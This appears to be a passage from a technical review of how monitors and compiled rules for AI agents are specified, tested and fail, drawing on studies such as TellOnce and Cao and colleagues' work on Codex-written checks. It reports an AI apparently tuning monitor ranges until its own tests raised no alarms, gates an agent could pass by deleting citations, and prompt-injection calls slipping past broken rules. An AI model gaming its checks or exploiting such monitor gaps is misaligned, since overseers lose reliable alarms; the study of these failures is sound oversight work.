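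### Published rubrics for similar rules

The closest published match to the four properties is a checklist in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which asks the designers of a robot to specify five things for each condition they monitor:

- the assumption or constraint
- the signal and how often it updates
- the threshold or decision rule
- the response and its deadline
- who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event

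This covers most of the first three properties. But the checklist has no scores, and a threshold could satisfy it even if nobody has measured an error rate.

*RulePilot* (2025) describes a computer security system in which an LLM writes rules that search company logs for signs of an attack. An LLM judge rates each rule from 0 to 1 on logical consistency, syntax, readability, coverage of the conditions, risk of false positives and negatives, and efficiency. Rules written with the system scored higher on all six criteria than rules the same models wrote without it. When comparing pairs of rules, the judge and one human expert usually preferred the same one (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85). Agreement was measured only on these preferences, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions together with the expert.

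Reading a rule may not reveal whether it works, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The rule should detect someone who creates a login profile for a cloud account and logs in shortly afterwards. In the expert-reviewed comparison, the plain GPT-4o rule is criticized for counting the two kinds of event without connecting them. RulePilot's rule connects them, but as printed it first keeps only events whose name equals both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin". Each event has only one name, so unless this is a misprint, the rule can never match anything.

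The researchers also ran the rules on logs of simulated attacks. For attacks that steal credentials, every match was correct, but the rules found only 45% of the relevant log entries. For attacks that gain extra access rights, they found 21%. A rater can guess at the risk of false negatives from a rule's text, but measuring the rate requires running the rule.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) scores LLM-generated rules for catching malicious email separately on detection, robustness and cost, and compares them with human expert-written rules that the model has not seen. The evaluation doesn't require perfect precision because an alarm from these rules usually leads to a closer look instead of immediate action.

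Experts can find some faults by reading the rules. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts audited model-written rules for detecting network intrusions, and in the simplest scenario they marked 70% as wrong or in need of changes. One expert found a rule whose message described an attack on remote logins but whose condition detected file-sharing traffic.

A rubric also needs testing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tests its quality measures by planting known defects in expert-written rubrics and checking whether the measures detect them. Someone could test the four-property rubric similarly by removing the deadline or the unit from a good monitor and checking whether raters lower the score for the affected property. Nobody will know how well two raters would agree until someone runs such a test.

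### Three versions of the copying monitor

The first version is the draft "watch for unusual changes and be careful". The second is the record from the translation step, which has a signal, a scope and a response but a blank threshold. The finished version uses a log in which the database itself records the row, column and time of every change. It also has the named settings, the table of responses and the results from 200 normal nights.

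| | First draft | Record with a blank threshold | Finished monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | **Fail.** "Unusual changes" could refer to almost any signal. | **Partial.** Edit times reveal changed rows, but not deleted or new ones. | **Pass.** The change log covers all three, and the agent can't write to it. |
| Parameterised | **Fail.** There is no table, period or limit. | **Partial.** The tables and period are explicit, but the limit is blank and there is no safety margin. | **Pass.** The table, margin, limit and login-date exception all have explicit values. |
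| Actionable | **Fail.** "Be careful" is not a response. | **Partial.** The agent copies edited rows again, but nobody has planned for a second alarm or a failed query. | **Pass.** Every verdict has a response, and the table's owner handles second alarms. |
| Calibrated | **Fail.** There is nothing to measure. | **Fail.** Without a limit, the monitor has no error rates. | **Partial.** False alarms occurred on 10% of nights, and second alarms on 1%. The miss rate is unknown. |

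The second version is most likely to mislead a reviewer, because it looks complete and has only one blank. The company can start using the finished version before measuring the miss rate, because a false first alarm does little harm.

### Translating the check back into words

Suppose a model translated "nobody edits the source during the copy" as "the agent doesn't edit the source during the copy". The check would read the change log and count only edits from the agent's account, so it would miss every correction by a colleague. It would still score as well as the correct monitor on the first three properties. It would score better on false alarms, with none in 200 nights, because the agent only reads from the source.

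A person could find this mistake by reading the check in plain English, which is why ContrAgent translates its formulas back. A model can also compare the check with the requirement, but if it has just read the requirement, it may read the same meaning into the check. The preprint *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two models. The first describes the formal text in English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formal text.

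In one of the paper's examples, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The first model describes the formal version as returning everything except the last element, and the second flags that the wrong element is removed. For the faulty copying check, the first model should write something like "the agent's account makes no edits", which differs visibly from "nobody edits".

The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, drawn from textbook programs and mathematics problems. About a third of the formal texts were rewrites that looked different but meant the same, so a judge could not succeed just by noticing changes. All 182 faulty program specifications had passed formal verification. The score was the average of the share of faithful texts that the method accepted and the share of faulty texts that it rejected.

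A single model that saw both sides scored 80 to 84, depending on the formal language. With a list of harmless rewrites and common errors in its instructions, it scored 83 to 89. The two-model method scored 88 to 93. Most of this last gain came from accepting more of the faithful texts. For Lean, the share of faulty texts it rejected fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. Someone checking monitors may prefer the single model in that case, because a needless review does less harm than a wrong check in use. In a variant where the second model also saw the formal text, the two-model method's advantage shrank as that model got stronger and disappeared with the strongest one.

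In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also translate the English description back into a formula. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas can be true, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Among 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, those that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original wording as those that passed, according to a separate language-model measure.

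The researchers acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove the translation is right. "The agent doesn't edit the source" would be unchanged after translation into English and back, so the two formulas would agree even though both were wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the same warning about round trips. A failed test doesn't show which of the three translations contains the mistake. For a monitor, comparing the two English texts is therefore more important.

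### Finding a trace on which two readings disagree

Translating a rule back into natural language doesn't help if the original sentence is ambiguous, because both readings may fit it. *The Power of Reframing* (2026) presents LLMon, an interactive tool that builds monitors from temporal logic or English. When a user describes a new temporal operator, a language model rephrases the description in several ways and writes code for each version. The tool then searches for traces on which the versions disagree, and produces written descriptions to help the user choose.

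This method would suit Yu and colleagues' airline policy, in which one "yes" from the user may or may not cover several changes. A trace that separates the two readings needs only three events:

| Event | Each change needs its own "yes" | One "yes" covers the batch |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "yes" to two announced changes | Not violated | Not violated |
| The agent makes the first change | Not violated | Not violated |
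| The agent makes the second change | Violated | Not violated |

The airline's staff can say, without reading any code, whether the third event should raise an alarm. In the copying example, the trace that separates the two rules is one in which a colleague edits a copied row, because this violates "nobody edits" but satisfies "the agent doesn't edit".

For logical formulas, a solver can do the search. Amrollahi and colleagues use one to check whether any situation makes one formula true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver can return such a situation as a counterexample. Neither method can find a difference that depends on a reading missing from all the versions. For example, if every version treats "nobody" as "the agent", they will all give the same result on every trace.

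### Testing rules against each other

Rules that are each correct may still conflict with one another. A solver can also test for this by looking for a situation that satisfies all of the rules at once. But a set of prohibitions nearly always passes, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. The rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the tools for authenticating, would pass too.

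The test therefore needs an extra condition *S*, which describes a situation that the agent has to handle. The solver then looks for a way to satisfy

*R*₁ ∧ *R*₂ ∧ … ∧ *R*ₙ ∧ *S*

where the *R*s are the rules and ∧ means "and". For the authentication rule, *S* would be "the user eventually receives an answer".

The copying monitor could have two such rules. One requires a success report for every table by 7:00, and the other holds the report after a second alarm until the table's owner answers. Without *S*, the solver finds no conflict, because the agent can satisfy both rules on a night with no second alarm. If *S* is "a second alarm occurs and the owner is asleep until 8:00", the agent can't satisfy both. The response plan from earlier avoids the conflict by letting the software report the table as incomplete. The solver only tests the situations it receives, so someone has to think of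 the sleeping owner first.

### TellOnce: tests before a check goes live

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) combines several of these ideas in a system that learns from users' corrections. If someone tells a coding agent to delete its temporary files before finishing, the system tries to turn the instruction into a lasting rule with a check.

A first experiment tested whether checks are worth using. The researchers collected 142 cases in which an agent acted against a correction from a single user, and turned some of them into 19 tasks with 29 preference checks. The prompts did not mention the preferences. The table shows the average share of preferences that six models followed.

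| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All rules in words | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules in words | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria, and a checker during the work | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules made almost no difference, but compiling them added 16 points. The last condition changes both the form of the rules and the presence of a checker, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All the preferences also came from one person.

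When TellOnce learns a rule, it first decides how long the rule should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" ends with the task, but the same request "in this project" becomes a lasting rule. A compiler then assigns each lasting rule one of four outcomes:

- **Program.** Ordinary software checks the rule. This is possible only for rules that apply everywhere, have no conditions or exceptions, and fit one of three types: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, or a field that must equal a fixed value.
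- **LLM check.** A language model judges compliance from written criteria and specified evidence.
- **Guidance only.** The rule is clear but has no check that passed the tests, so the agent just sees it in words.
- **Inactive.** The rule is ambiguous, so the system neither shows nor checks it.

The first category is so narrow that even the copying monitor, which ordinary software can run, would not qualify, because it applies only to certain tables and has an exception for login dates. A monitor "compiled" in TellOnce will therefore often be a well-specified question for a language model.

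A check has to pass these tests before the system uses it:

1. The compiler writes 3 to 9 cases, including compliance, violation and a situation where the rule doesn't apply.
2. A separate model call reviews the check without seeing the compiler's labels or reasons. It judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning, and labels every case itself. A single disagreement rejects the check.
3. The system runs the actual check on every case, and all verdicts must match the labels.
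4. After a failure, the compiler may revise the check, for up to three rounds. If the check still fails, the rule becomes guidance only or inactive.

One of the preprint's examples is the rule "in this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed". Suppose a comment explains that the program retries once because an old proxy closes idle connections. Shortening the comment complies with the rule, and deleting it while keeping the retry violates it. An edit in another project falls outside the rule. If the earlier version of the file is missing, the verdict is "unknown", which TellOnce doesn't count as compliance.

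The researchers tried the compiler on 31 rules. It correctly declined to write a check for each of the 19 rules that the available evidence could not settle. It wrote checks for 11 of the other 12, and 8 of those checks passed every test case. The other four checkable rules would run without a check, which is safer than using a wrong one but leaves the agent's compliance with those rules unverified.

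A few cases can't cover much, and the blind review can miss errors because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, both wrote and reviewed the checks in the experiments. Hiding the labels stops the reviewer from copying them, but if the model misreads a rule the same way both times, the reviewer's labels will still match the hidden ones. A case from the user would be stronger evidence.

The main experiments used three simulated users with fixed preferences. TellOnce learned from their corrections on one set of tasks, and the researchers then tested it on new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena tasks involve working in a changing set of files, and the MemoryArena tasks in the test involve planning travel. The table shows how often the final answer broke at least one preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the best of the alternatives.

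| Agent and benchmark | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules in words | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

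Checking and revising cut violations by about 15 or 16 points on ClawArena. On MemoryArena they cut violations by less than 3 points, and most of the improvement came from good natural-language rules. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. The ClawArena results varied a lot across the three users, with standard deviations of up to 16 points for the natural-language rules.

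GPT-6 Luna also simulated the users and scored the final answers. Full TellOnce uses the same model to check answers before delivery, so some of its advantage may come from tailoring answers to the scorer. Having people score a sample of the answers would show how much.

### Replaying a monitor on old runs

Replaying a compiled check on recorded runs shows what it does in situations that nobody thought to write a test case for. Replay takes almost no time, and Gurram's rule-based monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per trace on 4,080 recorded traces. The simplest result of a replay is the monitor's firing profile, the share of runs in which it raises an alarm. A monitor that fires on every run or on none needs investigation, because its alarms don't distinguish one run from another.

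The preprint *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, by Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), profiles eight monitors on 220 runs of an auditing system. The system processed sets of ten financial documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, the researchers ran it once on clean documents and once on documents with a planted error, such as a wrong total. The system was unfinished and had two known defects.

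| Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Whether extracted data has support in the documents | 100% | 10,057 |
| Whether the system processed every expected document | 100% | 220 |
| Two other monitors of extraction quality | 27% and 4% | 79 |
| Completeness compared with other runs, and time spent per stage | 41% together | 97 |
| Two monitors of efficiency | 0% | 0 |

The two monitors that always fired did so for different reasons. The first had found a real defect, since the system treated every document as an invoice. The second fired because the test software counted hidden files and so expected 20 documents where only 10 existed. Both had the same firing profile, so someone had to look into the cause to tell them apart. According to the preprint, sorting the alarms by severity left only 243 for people to investigate, but 220 of those came from the counting error.

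The preprint doesn't discuss the two silent monitors, whose zeros follow from its totals. At least one of them probably could not fire. According to the description, it compares each document with the others in the same run and raises an alarm if the document lies more than three standard deviations above the average. But in a group of ten, even the most extreme document can lie at most

(10 − 1)/√10 ≈ 2.85

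standard deviations above the average, because an extreme value also raises the average and the standard deviation. (With the other common formula for the standard deviation, the maximum is exactly 3, which still isn't more than 3.) Replay would reveal the silence, and the arithmetic explains it.

A profile between the extremes doesn't prove that a monitor works either. The alarms looked the same on runs with the planted errors as on clean runs. Boston and colleagues conclude that the system's defects masked the errors. The monitors might also have missed them in a sound system, because a wrong total on an invoice needn't affect how completely or quickly the software reads it. A replay should therefore compare a monitor's profiles on good and bad runs whenever someone knows which are which.

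A monitor's silence is harder to interpret when failures are rare. If a colleague edits a copied row on one night in 50, a monitor that catches every such edit would stay silent through 200 randomly chosen nights less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If such edits happen on one night in 1,000, the same monitor would stay silent about 82% of the time, so a silent replay would be little evidence of whether the monitor works.

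The faulty copying check, which counts only the agent's own edits, never fires on the 200 normal nights, while the correct one fires on 20, so the faulty check looks better on those nights alone. An administrator can tell them apart by running a test copy, changing one address after the agent has read it, and seeing which check raises an alarm. The same test should include a deleted customer, a new customer and a changed login date, none of which should raise an alarm. Well-formed checks can still miss failures that nobody thought to test, as Cao and colleagues found with checks that agents wrote for themselves.

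## How monitors written by models fail

A check written by a language model can run without errors, read real signals and still raise no alarm when the task fails. Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens when agents write checks for their own programs, and looked for the cause. Studies of model-written rules for other kinds of software have found other faults, some of which the four properties don't cover.

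### An experiment with changed environments

Each agent in this preprint writes a program, such as a set of rules for steering a submarine in an arcade game, that then runs without calling a model. The agent studies the program's failures and revises the code. In some program formats, it must also list the assumptions behind its rules and write a check for each one. A new version replaces the old one only if it performs the task better, so nothing in this process rewards good checks.

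The study covered five task domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, service autoscaling (adding and removing servers as traffic changes), and AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from simulated apps. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the main author and repeated some parts with six other models.

The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment. In one Seaquest change, the player's torpedoes destroy the divers that the submarine is supposed to rescue. In one AppWorld change, a payments app swaps the sender and the receiver in its lists. Model sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and a change counted only if the task was still possible. Three definitions determine the results:

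- A check is *broken*, and raises an alarm, after at least three contradictions that also outnumber its confirmations. In AppWorld, a single contradiction is enough.
- A *task failure* occurs when a program keeps less than half of its original average score over ten episodes in the changed environment.
- A *miss* is a task failure for which a monitor raises an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

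To measure repair on the same failures, the researchers asked the model that wrote the program to revise it, whether or not there had been an alarm, and didn't tell it what had changed. They counted a repair as successful if the revised program got back to at least half of the original score.

### What Codex's checks missed

The researchers compared the programs' own checks with two other monitors. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when an episode has fewer than half the usual number of successes, such as rescued divers. The *general monitor* learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when a run falls outside them. The last column shows how often it did so under a harmless change, meaning one that left the program working.

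| Domain | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Harmless changes flagged by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | – | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The outcome rule almost restates the definition of a task failure, so its low miss rates are unsurprising. They do show that the programs had an available signal that their checks didn't use. AppWorld has no such signal, because a program there can't observe whether its report is correct.

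The general monitor detects change more than failure, so it is useful only where a needless call to the agent has little downside. In Craftax, it also raised alarms on 68% of ordinary days. The programs' own checks raised needless alarms too, in 21% of ordinary Seaquest episodes.

The percentages depend heavily on which changes the researchers tested. Five of the 25 Seaquest changes caused 187 of the 295 failures, counting programs with and without checks. Two changes that affect divers account for 34 of the 87 failures that the checks missed. The 95% interval for Kangaroo ran from 13% to 91% when the researchers allowed for the small number of programs and changes.

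Another weakness of the AppWorld test is that the researchers chose its failure criterion after seeing results from two they had fixed in advance, which produced too few failures. They then registered the third criterion and repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures.

Changing the alarm threshold did not help much. In Seaquest, the researchers varied the number of contradictions needed for an alarm from 1 to 20, while still requiring more contradictions than confirmations. The checks missed 49 to 73% of failures and raised false alarms in 17 to 20% of ordinary episodes. When contradictions no longer had to outnumber confirmations, the most sensitive setting missed only 11% of failures but raised false alarms in 79% of ordinary episodes. Contradictions also occurred in normal play, so counting them could not separate good runs from bad ones. A lower threshold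 helped in service autoscaling, but Codex's checks still missed 44% of failures there.

### Repairs that nobody requested

Codex could repair most of the failures once someone called it. Of the failures that raised no alarm, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs in formats without checks. The repaired Seaquest programs kept 81% of their original performance under the change, up from 5% before the repair. Nearly all the Seaquest failures in this test came from three changes. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, seldom repaired failures in service autoscaling.

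To estimate how much the missing alarms reduce task success, Cao and colleagues replayed recorded episodes as ten-day deployments in which the environment changes before day 4. Alarms could start at most one repair session per deployment. The table shows total task success over the ten days as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change.

| What calls Codex | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
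|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A perfect repairer triggered by the program's own checks would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling. The Seaquest checks did badly partly because each deployment allowed only one session, and in 24 of 61 deployments a false alarm used it up before the change. If these false alarms had not used up the session, the checks would have reached 0.60.

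These replays cover only deployments that failed. When the researchers included harmless changes in service autoscaling, the general monitor called Codex in 83% of deployments, and the program's own checks called it in 42%. The general monitor was still the better choice unless a repair session took more than 3.7 days of work.

### A correct check that never applied

One Codex program for Seaquest has a rule that steers the submarine towards a diver. One of its assumptions is "Overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." When the submarine overlaps the diver, the check tests whether the number of divers on board has gone up. Otherwise, it gives no verdict.

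One change makes divers swim away when the submarine comes near. The submarine never reaches a diver, so the check gives no verdict in any of the ten episodes, and rescues fall from 3.6 per episode to zero without an alarm. The check is correct, since overlapping a diver would still add one to the count. But the program also relied on the submarine reaching the divers it pursued, an assumption Codex had not listed.

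Such omissions seem to be common. Two language models judged whether the authors had written down the dependency that broke in each of 90 failures of programs with declared assumptions. The models did not know which failures the checks had detected. One answered yes in 40% of cases and the other in 51%, and they agreed only moderately.

Cao and colleagues separate what a monitor reads from how it decides:

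*M*(*h*) = *g*(φ(*h*))

Here *h* is the recorded history of the run, φ selects the values that the monitor reads, and *g* turns them into an alarm or no alarm. Adjusting a threshold changes *g*. As in Ferrando's test for signals, if φ selects the same values from a good run and a bad run, no choice of *g* can separate them. The monitor's *coverage* is the range of relevant facts that φ selects.

To test whether coverage was the problem, the researchers added more *relations* to the checks without changing the programs. A relation is one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers on board changes within 500 steps. The check raises an alarm when the statistic leaves its normal range. In Seaquest, they first added relations that had distinguished changed from unchanged runs of other programs, about seven per failure. The miss rate fell from 52% to 4%. Adding the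 same number of unrelated relations left the miss rate at 50%.

Choosing the informative relations required knowing about the change, but random relations worked as well if there were enough of them. The checks missed 51% of the Seaquest failures with 1 random relation, 47% with 2, 40% with 4, 25% with 8, 14% with 16 and 4% with 32. With 32, they missed 4% of the failures in service autoscaling and 15% in Kangaroo. The relations came from the general monitor and used its 20 ordinary episodes, which the original checks didn't have. The relations may also share the monitor's tendency to react to harmless changes.

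A less demanding remedy is to record how often each check applies. In the diver example, confirmations fall to zero, which signals trouble even though the check never fails. The researchers learned each check's normal range of contradictions from the ordinary episodes and raised an alarm when contradictions fell outside that range. This missed 61% of Seaquest failures, with false alarms in 3% of ordinary episodes. Adding the normal range of confirmations reduced the misses to 15%, with false alarms in 4%. They had chosen these settings on the same data. With the settings fixed, the rule missed 11 to 20% of failures in other sets of Codex programs, but 48% for programs by the six other models.

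### Telling the author what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions presented checks as part of the program and did not mention deployment. For a new set of programs, the researchers added a paragraph explaining that the program would run alone, that the game might change without notice, and that the author could be called back only if an assumption broke. They did the same in AppWorld.

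| Author and domain | Missed, standard instructions | Missed, with the paragraph | Ordinary runs with an alarm, standard | Ordinary runs with an alarm, with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

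All 16 Seaquest programs written with the paragraph checked that rescues continued within a certain time, and none of the standard programs did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70%, about as many as before. The AppWorld programs couldn't observe their own success, so Codex had them get the same information in two ways and compare the answers. For example, a program might request a filtered list from an app, filter the full list itself, and check that the two match.

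The three open models still missed 84 to 100% of their failures. Mistral's lower figure under the standard instructions is misleading because half of the programs it wrote with them raised an alarm every day, whatever happened. The paragraph therefore helps only a model that can turn it into suitable checks.

The Seaquest version also does more than state a purpose. It tells the author to write assumptions that fail "when the game no longer lets the program achieve its mission", which comes close to asking for an outcome check. The standard AppWorld instructions already explained that the program would run unattended and that a failed check would raise an alarm, yet Codex's checks missed 95% there. The request to cover the final result may matter more than knowing who will respond to the alarm, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

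The researchers had registered predictions that the informed checks would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld, but the checks missed fewer in both. Of the study's 120 registered predictions, 69 held, 36 failed, and most of the others were undetermined.

### Conditions that software can't read

Unlike the diver check, model-written rules often have no signal to read. To measure the effect of leaving such rules untested, Yu and colleagues ran their compiler repeatedly on a fixed set of candidates with different tests switched off. With all the tests off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules it produced could never work. With only the test for missing arguments off, 3 of the 10 airline rules were unusable.

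Someone will soon notice an airline rule that permanently blocks its tool. In AgentDojo, a missing argument instead made the conditions of some prohibitions always false, so they never blocked anything. Attackers' calls ran in 15 of 105 trials on tasks in the messaging app Slack. After the compiler replaced the unreadable condition with a broader one, none ran. But a rule may still be poor after a repair makes its condition readable. The broader condition rejects any recipient the user hasn't named, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

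Vague wording has been measured less. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses language models to translate policy documents into rules, lists unclear conditions and dropped qualifiers among its recurring failures. It also warns that fixed fields can blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall".

### Checks that can't fail

Engineers who verify computer chips write assertions, statements about a design's signals that software tests against the design's possible behaviours. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) examines assertions written by language models. Four of 20 assertions for a simple adder used a signal called `tmp`, which appeared in the written specification but not in the design. One of them has the form "if `tmp` is on, the sum has a certain value". An if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so if `tmp`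 is never on, the assertion is *vacuously* true and can never fail.

Across two larger designs and two systems for generating assertions, 22 to 33% of the assertions were vacuous, and a count of passed assertions would include all of them. (The paper reports 35.88% for the highest case, but its counts, 75 of 224, give 33.5%.)

Gates that decide whether an agent has finished a step can have the same fault. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study such gates in *Bounded Loops*. A gate that requires every citation in a report to be valid will accept a report with no citations, so an agent can pass by deleting them. The researchers found 47 gates with this fault in their own published catalogue, in code that had passed review. This count comes from one catalogue, so it doesn't show how often models write such gates.

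One of the 47 was a gate for catching invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the list of known law reports, so it never examined invented cases cited to a report that wasn't on the list. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in the test collection. But the repairs had fitted the gates to those test cases, and when the researchers introduced a new kind of damage, the gates accepted 23.3% of the outputs damaged that way.

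A check can also be true but irrelevant without being vacuous. *SemLoc* (2026) tests constraints that a language model writes to help locate bugs. Of these constraints, 32.0% held, but no failing test violated them. One example is a loop condition that keeps a position below the size of a list, which has nothing to do with the bug. *Quokka* (2025) uses models to write invariants, statements that stay true throughout a loop, to speed up proofs about programs. In a random sample of 50 proofs that ran out of time, 19 invariants merely repeated the statement to be proved, 9 were trivial, and only 7 were wrong. Because the sample contains only unsuccessful attempts, these shares do not apply to all model-written invariants.

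As with the faulty copying check, it takes a test case with a real violation to expose any of these.

### Invented thresholds and missing responses

After the Seaquest programs were finished, Cao and colleagues asked Codex to write a separate monitor for each one. The monitors written from a plain request missed 25% of the failures and raised alarms in 0.8% of ordinary episodes. When the researchers then asked for broad coverage, with the normal range of every number in the observations, the new monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of ordinary episodes.

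Codex was also told that ranges based on a few episodes are too narrow, and that it had to test on at least four ordinary episodes it had set aside. The false-alarm rate fell only to 99.6%. Each monitor had raised no alarms in Codex's final test, which typically used six recordings, yet each raised alarms in at least 90% of new episodes. A monitor with a 90% false-alarm rate would stay silent on six fairly sampled recordings only about once in a million times, so Codex had presumably adjusted the ranges until its test recordings raised no alarms.

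Missing responses have received less study. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports 26 outputs in which a part was missing or of the wrong kind, such as an obligation without a response. This figure combines several faults, so it doesn't show how often the response was missing. A strict output grammar helps because it can require the response field, but it can't ensure that anyone will be available to act on a response such as "notify the administrator".

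### Changed meanings and lost exceptions

A compiled rule may be well formed, have a signal and a response, and still mean something different from the sentence it was compiled from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translating model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. This warning is a reason to check translations, but it doesn't measure how often they go wrong.

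*Enhancing Large Language Models for Hardware Verification* (2025) describes models that write an assertion for an "else" branch but leave out the conditions of the "if" before it. The same mistake could turn "if the order is over 100, ask a manager; otherwise refund it" into a rule that every order gets an immediate refund. The models also confused effects that occur immediately with effects that occur one clock cycle later. An agent monitor with that fault would check for an approval at the wrong step.

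The material a model reads can also introduce errors. Mali and Karfa gave a model an adder design with a deliberate bug and asked it for assertions. Only 5 of the 14 it wrote held for the correct design. A model that reads the copying agent's script instead of the task could similarly write a monitor that treats the script's mistakes as intended.

Some rules change meaning after the model has written them. The access-control study exported its policies to a program that can't evaluate conditions. In the simplest export, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) became unconditional, so a permission meant only for working hours, for example, would apply at any hour. LabGuard's compiler, by contrast, would reject a rule that it couldn't enforce.

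When Yu and colleagues let a model write rules freely, some came out reversed and blocked the case they were meant to permit. These reversals disappeared when the model could only complete the phrase "block when" and software derived the rest. The restriction doesn't help if the model picks the wrong condition or leaves out an exception.

Their airline policy prohibits changes to basic-economy bookings but makes such an exception for cabin upgrades if the flights stay the same. The compiled rule blocks every use of the tool for changing flights, including these upgrades. In a sample of refusals from successful runs, all 15 by this rule concerned cabin changes, and the researchers identified four as definite errors.

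The comparison with hand-written rules could not reveal this fault because the person who wrote them had left out the same exception. On the recorded runs for the airline, the hand-written rules also refused all 228 of the cases that the compiled rules refused.

Exceptions to exceptions are harder still. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C revokes B". Language models get these rules wrong when they judge cases directly, so the paper has a model write each route to eligibility as a separate branch and lets a solver combine them. The solver applies the written branches correctly, but it can't add one that the model left out.

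### Which faults the four properties catch

| Fault | Example | Evidence of frequency in model-written checks | Property that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable condition | A rule reads an argument the tool doesn't have | Measured for agent rules | Observable |
| Vague condition | "Unusual changes" | Mostly argued | Observable |
| Always true | An assertion depends on a signal that is never on | Measured for chip designs | Calibrated, if someone measures the miss rate |
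| Local effect instead of outcome | The diver check | Measured for agents' programs | None reliably |
| Invented threshold | Ranges fitted to six recordings | Measured for Codex in Seaquest | Calibrated |
| Alarm without a response | An obligation with no action | Counted only together with other faults | Actionable |
| Changed meaning | A missing "if" condition | Mostly individual cases | None reliably |
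| Lost exception | The cabin upgrade | Individual cases | Calibrated, if the false alarms come to light |

"Parameterised" is absent from the last column because explicit limits and exceptions make other faults easier to find but don't make the values right.

Narrow coverage is the most serious gap because every individual check may pass the rubric. The diver check, for example, passes on observability because it has the signals its condition needs. Even a measured miss rate helps only if the test includes the relevant kind of failure. Codex's original Seaquest checks missed 39% of failures under the nine changes that the researchers wrote themselves, but 59% under the changes written without seeing the programs. An author who tests a monitor only on failures they thought of while writing it will probably underestimate its miss rate.

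Sets of rules have the same gap. Yu and colleagues' compiler extracted candidate rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 13 did so because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some of o1's rules protected only the files in their examples. Scoring the existing rules one by one wouldn't reveal what is missing, so a reviewer has to start from the task and look for failures that no check would catch.

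The finished monitor for the overnight copy can miss a fault in the copying software. Suppose an update cuts off every address after 40 characters. The monitor still releases the success report, because nobody has edited the source and the row counts match. A second check could compare the values of 1,000 randomly chosen rows in the two databases. If the fault affects 1% of a table's rows, this check will miss it less than once in 10,000 nights. But if one address in 200,000 is out of date, the sample has only a 0.5% chance of including it. The company therefore needs both this comparison and the monitor on edits.

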